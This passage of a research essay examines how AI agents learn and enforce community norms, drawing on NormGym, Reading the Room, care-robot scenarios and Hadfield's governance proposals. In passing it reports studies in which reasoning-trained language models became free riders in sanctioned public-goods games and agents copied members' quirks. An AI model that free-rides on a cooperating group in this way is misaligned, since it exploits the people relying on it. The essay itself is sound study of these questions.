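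The model improved at the exercises, even on norms it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 17 to 47 per cent at picking the norm, and from 53 to 80 per cent at judging other agents' moves, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

Little of this carried over to the full game. The model's joint success rate on the 17 norms was zero before training and stayed at zero after training on judgment alone. The combined exercise raised it to 13.7 per cent, or 7 successes in 51 café episodes (three for each norm). The other exercises led to 0, 1 and 2 successes out of 51. These numbers are too small to rank the exercises with confidence.

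After training, the model still hardly revised its guesses when it saw others punished. The evidence may have been easier to use in the exercise in judging moves, where the examples included the history of other agents' sanctions, than in the game, where the model had to notice each red cross as it appeared and remember it. The experiment also provides little evidence about stronger models, because this model completed under a quarter of its errands before training and had to learn more than norms.

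### Complying without enforcing

Neither test lets the newcomer punish anyone, although the definition of normative competence that Li and colleagues adopt, from a 2026 paper by Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, includes adjusting one's own sanctioning as well as one's compliance. The exercise in judging other agents' moves comes closest, because it trains a model to recognise violations. But a model that recognises a violation would not necessarily give something up to punish the violator. The berry agents needed a long time to learn to punish, even when they were rewarded for it.

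Other researchers have tested language models as punishers, but with familiar norms of fairness and cooperation. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models watched one player divide money with another over 60 trials, and could punish an unfair division although it did not affect them. The paper reports that the models put emotion ahead of cost when deciding. In a similar experiment in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents without distinct personalities in their prompts always punished, whereas people's responses vary. After the researchers refined the agents to behave more like people, punishment fell by 16 per cent when nobody else could see it.

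This readiness to punish doesn't necessarily make a group cooperate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a public goods experiment in which the option to punish had raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. The same option lowered contributions among language models of every size tested, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let models choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, and reports that models trained to reason at length became free riders.

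These results matter for the theory of silly rules because both versions of the theory require more than punishment. On the practice account, punishment must change what violators do next. On the information account, people must differ in how readily they punish, or a newcomer would learn nothing by watching them. Agents that all punish everything without changing one another's behaviour would meet neither condition.

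The two tests could not have shown a benefit from silly rules. Each of their communities has one norm and no important rule for it to support, and a prompt or a program makes the established members follow it. Li and colleagues found that weaker newcomers slowed the other agents down and lowered their rewards, but that harm came from the newcomers' clumsiness and is not evidence that the rule is worth having. NormGym could test the theory if several learning models replaced the scripted members, and if every community had a rule against something harmful but only half also had an arbitrary one.

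## What follows for AI systems that join human communities

*NormGym* opens with a new employee's first day in a care home. The employee has to learn unwritten expectations about where to walk without disturbing residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. A care robot in the same home would have to learn them the same way, from what people do and how they react.

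Some of the home's rules will be silly and others important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that a system that can't tell them apart will misjudge which rules vary from place to place and cut back on the wrong ones when it can't follow them all.

### Which rules change from place to place

Important rules serve a purpose, so they are likely to vary between communities only where there is a reason, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI system that doesn't distinguish the two would overestimate how often it will encounter familiar dress codes and underestimate how often it will encounter speed limits.

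Suppose a robot moves from one care home to another, where 95 per cent of the old home's important rules apply but only 25 per cent of its silly ones. If the old home had equal numbers of each, a robot that didn't distinguish between them would expect any given rule to carry over 60 per cent of the time. It would keep following customs that the new home doesn't have, and it would be quite unsure whether to check a resident's name before handing out medicine.

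A system with records from hundreds of homes could learn that rules about dress vary from home to home and rules about medicine hardly do, without a theory of why. The distinction between arbitrary rules and other rules is therefore most useful to a system that knows only one or two communities, but such a system also has the most trouble drawing it.

Some important rules also vary for no good reason. Drivers keep left in some countries and right in others, so a system that expected important rules to be the same everywhere would drive on the wrong side of the road after crossing a border. To tell whether a rule is arbitrary, it is better to ask whether a different rule would work equally well if everyone followed it. Communities can also lack important rules because nobody knows they are needed, as when European farmers adopted maize without treating it with alkali.

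*NormGym* can't show whether a model wrongly assumes that every rule applies everywhere, because Li and colleagues kept the hidden norm the same when they moved the newcomer to an unfamiliar place.

### When there is no time for every rule

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that treating every enforced rule as equally important works well in ordinary circumstances. It works badly when following them all is too burdensome, because an AI system will then presumably cut back on all of them equally.

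Suppose a storm has cut the power and left the care robot with one hour of battery for an evening round that takes two. Half of the round is spent on customs. The robot serves residents in order of age, takes the long way round a dead resident's chair, and waits for each resident to return its greeting.

| Task | Normal time | If the robot halves everything | If it puts important rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
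| Give 20 residents their medicine | 40 minutes | 10 residents go without | Everyone gets it |
| Turn 4 bed-bound residents to prevent pressure sores | 20 minutes | 2 residents stay unturned | Everyone is turned |
| Keep three customs, each taking a minute per resident | 60 minutes | Half the customs lapse | All the customs lapse |

A robot that learned only from people's reactions could easily treat important and arbitrary rules alike, because reactions are a poor guide to importance. Balafoutas and colleagues found that bystanders punished serious violations no more than mild ones, and in *NormGym* every violation brings the same penalty. A language model also learns about medicine from its training data, so it would be unlikely to treat a rule about medication as no more important than a seating custom. This error is therefore most likely in systems that learn only from sanctions, and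 with local rules that general knowledge doesn't cover.

The word limit in *Reading the Room* comes closest to testing this. The newcomers should have dropped the members' long-winded habits to make room for the norm, but they followed the norm less often. Their choice was easier than the robot's because nobody would have punished them for dropping the habits.

People often know when a rule stops applying. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Hadfield said in her 2020 talk that someone who sees many cars run a red light in the middle of the night, with no traffic around, may conclude that this is acceptable. A robot that had watched the staff during an earlier power cut might have learned which customs they suspend. But emergencies are rare, so the robot would have few chances to watch, and it should tell residents why it is skipping their greeting.

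### Rules whose purpose a machine cannot see

Putting important rules first could also go wrong. Perhaps the staff began waiting for a reply to their greeting because a slurred answer can be the first sign of a stroke, and newer staff have learned only that it is rude to hurry past. The robot would then have dropped an important rule because it couldn't see what the rule was for. Advice to compromise on silly rules works only if the system knows which rules are silly.

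When a system isn't sure, it can keep the rule, drop it or ask. Let p be the chance that the rule matters and H the harm if it matters and the system drops it. Let k be the loss from keeping the rule and a the loss from asking someone who knows. The average losses are:

- k for keeping the rule
- p × H for dropping it
- a + p × k for asking, because the system then keeps the rule only if it matters

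Suppose the custom of waiting for replies takes 20 minutes the robot could have spent on other care, and the robot sees a 5 per cent chance that the custom matters. If it does matter, dropping it leads on average to 1,000 minutes of additional care for a resident whose illness went unnoticed. Keeping the custom then loses 20 minutes, and dropping it loses an average of 50. Asking a nurse who answers in two minutes loses an average of 3, because the robot waits two minutes and has a 5 per cent chance of learning that it must spend the 20 minutes on the custom. If the answer took half an hour, asking would lose 31 minutes, and the robot should keep the custom. If the harm were only 100 minutes, dropping the custom would lose 5, and the robot should drop it unless it could get an answer in under four minutes.

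The calculation assumes that the person the robot asks knows the answer. The cooks who put ash in their maize could say only that it was their tradition, and some participants in the experiments by Partington and colleagues made up a danger to explain a prohibition that came without a reason. A robot would learn more by asking a nurse what happens when staff skip the greeting than by asking a resident why the custom exists.

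How a robot words its questions also affects the answers it gets. In the interview for AI2050, Hadfield describes an experiment in which some people judged whether a pictured outfit had short sleeves, and others judged whether the same outfit broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less likely to say that an outfit broke the rule than that it had short sleeves. A robot that asked only factual questions and applied the rules itself would therefore be stricter than the people it works for, so it should ask whether the action would be acceptable.

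Asking in advance also burdens the staff less. If a home has 50 customs of uncertain purpose and each question takes two minutes, answering them would take the staff 100 minutes in total, spread over the robot's first weeks. If the robot waited until a power cut to ask, it would be asking when the staff had least time.

A system that can't ask about a community's rules has less evidence about which ones matter. It should follow any rule that takes little effort. If it has to drop some, it could start with those that similar communities do without, with no harm. It should be most careful with rules about food, medicine and hygiene, where harm can take months to appear. Breaking a rule to see what happens is a poor test, because a reprimand shows that people enforce the rule but not whether it protects anyone.

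AI systems may sometimes be better than human newcomers at working out what a rule is for. A cook who has never heard of niacin can't know why the ash she adds to maize matters, but a system trained on medical texts could recognise its purpose at once.

### Should machines enforce silly rules?

A robot can follow a silly rule without correcting people who break it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what people would come to believe if many machines, such as self-driving cars, joined their communities and took no part in enforcing silly rules. They leave the question for future research, but their model allows a rough answer. The figures below are calculated from the model's payoffs and do not appear in the paper.

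In the model, people benefit from membership if a victim has a better than even chance that the bystander will protect her. In this example, 60 per cent of people punish violations, and machines replace a fifth of the bystanders. The model must also allow a machine to enforce one kind of rule and ignore the other. The last column gives a member's average gain from each important interaction, before signalling costs. R is the amount a victim gains if protected or loses if not.

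| People who punish | What the machines enforce | Bystanders who act on a silly breach | Bystanders who act on an important breach | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No machines present | 60% | 60% | +0.10R |
| 60% | Nothing | 48% | 48% | −0.02R |
| 60% | Important rules only | 48% | 68% | +0.18R |
| 60% | Both kinds | 68% | 68% | +0.18R |
| 40% | Silly rules only | 52% | 32% | −0.18R |

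Machines that enforce only important rules make the group almost twice as valuable to its members, but a member who judges it by how often silly rules are enforced sees that rate fall to 48 per cent and concludes that she should leave. She would reach that conclusion after about 250 silly interactions on average if she started with the confident tally of 30:20, and after about ten if she started with the shaken tally of 1.2:0.8. If she also counted important interactions, at a density of 0.9 her estimate would settle at exactly 50 per cent, and she would have no reason to prefer staying or leaving.

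The result depends on the share of bystanders that are machines and the share of people who punish. If 60 per cent of people punish, visible enforcement of silly rules falls below half only when machines make up more than a sixth of bystanders. If 70 per cent punish, machines must make up more than two-sevenths.

If people can tell machines from humans, the member can ignore the machines when she watches how others respond to breaches of silly rules, and she will correctly estimate that 60 per cent of people punish. She also has to know that the machines would act on a breach of an important rule. If she assumes they protect nobody, she will multiply 60 per cent by four-fifths, the human share of the community, get 48 per cent and leave anyway. At a density of 0.9, only one interaction in 50 pairs her with a machine under an important rule, so she would learn this slowly by watching.

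Labeling each machine with the rules it enforces would solve the problem. The machines would then remove only a fifth of her observations, leaving her 7.2 silly interactions to learn from for every important one, instead of nine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wonder whether machines that ignore silly rules would have the same effect as a lower density of silly rules. By this arithmetic, the effect is similar if people know which bystanders are machines and which rules they enforce, and considerably worse if they don't.

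Labels of this kind would need a public system to support them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses schemes for registering and identifying autonomous agents as part of the legal infrastructure that AI requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external infrastructure for identifying agents as increasingly important for security and monitoring. A register could also record which rules a machine enforces, though neither idea was designed with silly rules in mind.

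The case in the last row of the table is more worrying, and perhaps more likely. Machines can easily spot a missing badge or a forbidden word, but may be unable to do anything about an assault. In that group, 52 per cent of bystanders act on breaches of silly rules and only 32 per cent on breaches of important ones, so a member who relied on the silly rules would stay and be worse off. Hertz's findings suggest that real people would be slower to notice silence than action. If they learned twice as fast from seeing a breach punished as from seeing one ignored, a true rate of 52 per cent would look like 68 per cent. The same bias would make silent machines less harmful, because a true rate of 48 per cent would look like 65 per cent.

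The case for enforcing important rules is stronger. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI agents should take part in third-party punishment, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law, because people will otherwise have less reason to obey as machines replace human trading partners. The second row of the table shows the same effect in the model, where a group stops being worth joining when a fifth of the bystanders protect nobody.

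### How machine enforcement could change a rule

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worry that silly rules could become "reified" once robots learn and enforce them, so that the rules change their meaning and lose some of their value as signals. They don't explain how this would happen, but their theory suggests a mechanism. A neighbour's scolding is informative because she could have saved herself the trouble by keeping quiet, whereas the objections of a machine that responds to every uncovered head show only how somebody programmed it.

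Machine enforcement could also displace enforcement by people. If a machine at the door reminds everyone to cover their heads, people seldom have reason to correct one another. A newcomer then sees perfect compliance but doesn't learn whether her neighbours would enforce the rule themselves. If arbitrary rules give communities practice at enforcement, as Köster and colleagues suggest, the neighbours would lose that practice too.

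Machines could also keep a rule in force after people have stopped caring about it. In the village with the black funeral cloth, eight enforcers were too few to keep the custom going. If three machines that scold as sharply joined them, someone without the cloth could again expect scoldings equivalent to about 5.4 hours of work. Making the cloth takes only five hours, so the custom would continue even though most villagers no longer enforced it. Silly rules can normally change for no reason, but machines that learned a rule one year might keep it from changing the next.

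The 2018 model leaves out the burden of following rules, so it can't show how a dress code affects someone who would rather not wear a head covering. In many communities this burden falls mostly on one group, such as women or the young. The definition of a silly rule also doesn't exclude practices that do great harm. Female genital cutting is the clearest reason not to build a machine that enforces whatever its neighbours enforce.

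Because scolding takes effort, people stop enforcing many rules. A machine can object with almost no effort, so it could pursue breaches that no person would bother with. This removes a limit on how heavy the burden of rules can become. In the model, such easy enforcement would be an advantage, because silly rules help only when signalling takes little effort.

These considerations favour machines that comply with harmless silly rules, say openly that they are machines, and leave it to people to scold rule-breakers. They could still act on serious wrongs. This would leave some gaps in enforcement, but people could see where they were.

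### Teaching machines to read norms

*Reading the Room* takes the term "normative competence" from a 2026 chapter by Hadfield, *Can AI Be Governed? Only If We Build Normatively Competent AI*. She argues that developers can't install human values as fixed facts, because values come out of a group's interactions and keep changing. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, adds that static documents such as constitutions are not enough.

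In the AI2050 interview, Hadfield objects that current systems answer questions and write summaries without seeing how a community reacts. She would like a model that could stop and ask "Would this be okay?", consult a specialised model or quickly assemble a small jury. The abstract for *Alignment is social*, an ICML talk, also proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to justify their behaviour in ways that succeed in social debate, and using genuine jury procedures for human oversight.

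Hadfield doubts that developers can add this ability at the end by fine-tuning a model or putting a wrapper around it. The experiments only partly support her view. Fine-tuning did little for the small model in *NormGym*, but the add-on modules in *Reading the Room* helped newcomers follow norms, though they also copied members' quirks. Neither study tested building the ability in from the start, so neither shows that this would work better.

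Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell make the idea measurable. They separate competence, the ability to anticipate and avoid sanctions, from compliance, which is keeping to the community's classifications even when nobody is likely to punish a breach. An agent is competent to within ε if its average performance across many communities is at most ε below that of an agent that knew each community's rules from the start. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, ε can't reach zero.

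They suggest, citing the 2018 model, that dense sets of rules may make high competence possible. That depends largely on whether the rules have something in common. A newcomer who sees a hundred small breaches corrected learns a lot about whether people enforce rules, but not necessarily what the other rules are. The berry agents, for example, could not learn to avoid pink berries by avoiding green ones. If rules are unrelated and the newcomer can learn each one only by breaking it, more rules mean more punishments. *NormGym* gave each community a single norm, so it provides no evidence either way.

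They measure compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond what the community's own equilibrium would produce. Later actions count for less, but a serious breach counts no more than a trivial one. This could reproduce the error that Hadfield-Menell, one of its proposers, warned about in 2018. In the power cut, each of the robot's 60 customs takes one minute and each dose of medicine takes two. If the robot minimised only the number of breaches, it would keep every custom and give out no medicine.

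The community's classification can depend on the situation, so the measure can avoid this result if the community classifies skipping a greeting during a power cut as acceptable. The robot would then have to know about the exception, which is the hard part. Weighting breaches by seriousness would be simpler, though someone would have to set the weights.

The agenda also proposes Model Specification Institutions to settle what counts as acceptable. These would bring together citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries, chosen by democratic procedures rather than by AI developers. They would maintain a document of standards, produce examples for training, and answer questions that agents raise during their work. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. If an elected official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his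 re-election, the agent could consult a retailers' association's specification against yielding to political pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes these institutions among its mechanisms for AI agents.

Such an institution would do for machines roughly what the Lawspeaker did for medieval Icelanders. In the care-home calculation, it would greatly reduce the loss from asking. It would be less useful for a custom specific to one home, unless the staff and residents ran their own institution, which would take far more of their time than answering 50 questions.

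*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, although Leibo and Köster also helped run the berry experiments. The theory models a person's mind as something like a language model trained on the surrounding culture, which acts by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" People follow many norms out of habit and can't always put them into words, but they use deliberate reasoning to follow explicit rules such as laws.

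Leibo and colleagues criticise theories in which the researcher sets the payoffs by hand, because small changes in the payoffs can change the results dramatically and it is hard to say which values are right. Their examples include the models of Köster and colleagues and of Hadfield and Weingast. The worked example about machine bystanders is open to the same criticism. If a victim lost only half as much from being cheated as she gained from protection, membership would be worthwhile whenever more than a third of bystanders acted, so it would still be worthwhile after the fall to 48 per cent.

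If people work as this theory describes, a machine might not need to classify rules as silly or important. It could predict what a good care assistant would do in a power cut by completing patterns from its training data, which probably contains many stories of people putting manners aside in an emergency. But Wynn and colleagues found that their newcomers, who were also completing patterns, copied members' personal habits along with the enforced norm. A machine that works this way would need to attend to who gets punished as well as to what people do. In the theory, sanctions help norms persist, but the newcomers' failure shows that pattern completion doesn't guarantee that a system will use sanctions well.

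The proposals would have the care robot handle its greeting in different ways. Under Hadfield's approach, it would watch how people react and ask a colleague. The agenda would also let it consult a body that represents the home. A robot built on the theory of appropriateness would do whatever it predicted a care assistant would do, and might never notice that it had made a choice.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that developers can configure AI systems to follow rules but cannot make optimisation-based systems that are governed by norms. Hadfield and Weingast's framework assumes almost the opposite, since it describes agents only as rational maximisers and makes no claim about uniquely human qualities. The difference may not matter to a victim who needs a bystander to step in, as long as the machine reliably acts. It matters more when nobody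 is watching, because a system that weighs sanctions against gains will break a rule whenever the expected sanction is small enough. The agenda's separate measure of compliance at least lets researchers test for that weakness.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that, on the present course, agents taking over jobs such as driving, remote work and moderating organisations' rules may strain and eventually break the norms that people maintain. This risk is a good reason to want machines that understand silly rules, but a weaker reason to want more silly rules or machines that police them.

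### Cheaper ways to show that enforcement works

Even if silly rules provide information and practice, a community that includes machines might get both more easily in other ways. The evidence that such rules help comes mainly from simulated groups, and in the berry simulation the advantage faded. Ordering robots to enforce dress codes on that evidence would be rash.

A care home could publish a record of serious complaints, including how many witnesses spoke up and what happened next. In the 2018 model, the benefit of silly rules depends on how much they reveal about the share of punishers, and an accurate record would reveal the same thing without asking anybody to wear a particular colour. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest adapting the reputation networks that online marketplaces use, so that agents' past conduct is visible to those who deal with them. But records leave out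 wrongs that nobody reported, serious wrongs may be too rare to show a trend, and an institution that writes its own record has reason to make itself look good.

Drills would fill some of these gaps. A home could occasionally have an actor treat a resident rudely and see whether anyone objects, much as shops use mystery shoppers. Bystanders would practice confronting someone, and the home would learn how many of them object. But staff who suspected a drill might behave better than usual, and staff who later found out might resent the deception. Silly rules avoid these problems because people mostly take them seriously.

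An experiment could compare these options by having programs replace two of the eight players in the badge game proposed earlier. In some groups the programs would fine thieves but ignore wrong badges, and in others they would fine both. Half the groups in each condition would know which players were programs and what the programs enforced. Other groups would have no badge rule but would see an accurate count of how many bystanders had fined earlier thieves. After each round, the human players would bet on whether a bystander would protect them from the next theft. If the players who saw the count bet as accurately as those who watched the badges, the badges would be unnecessary, at least as a source of information.
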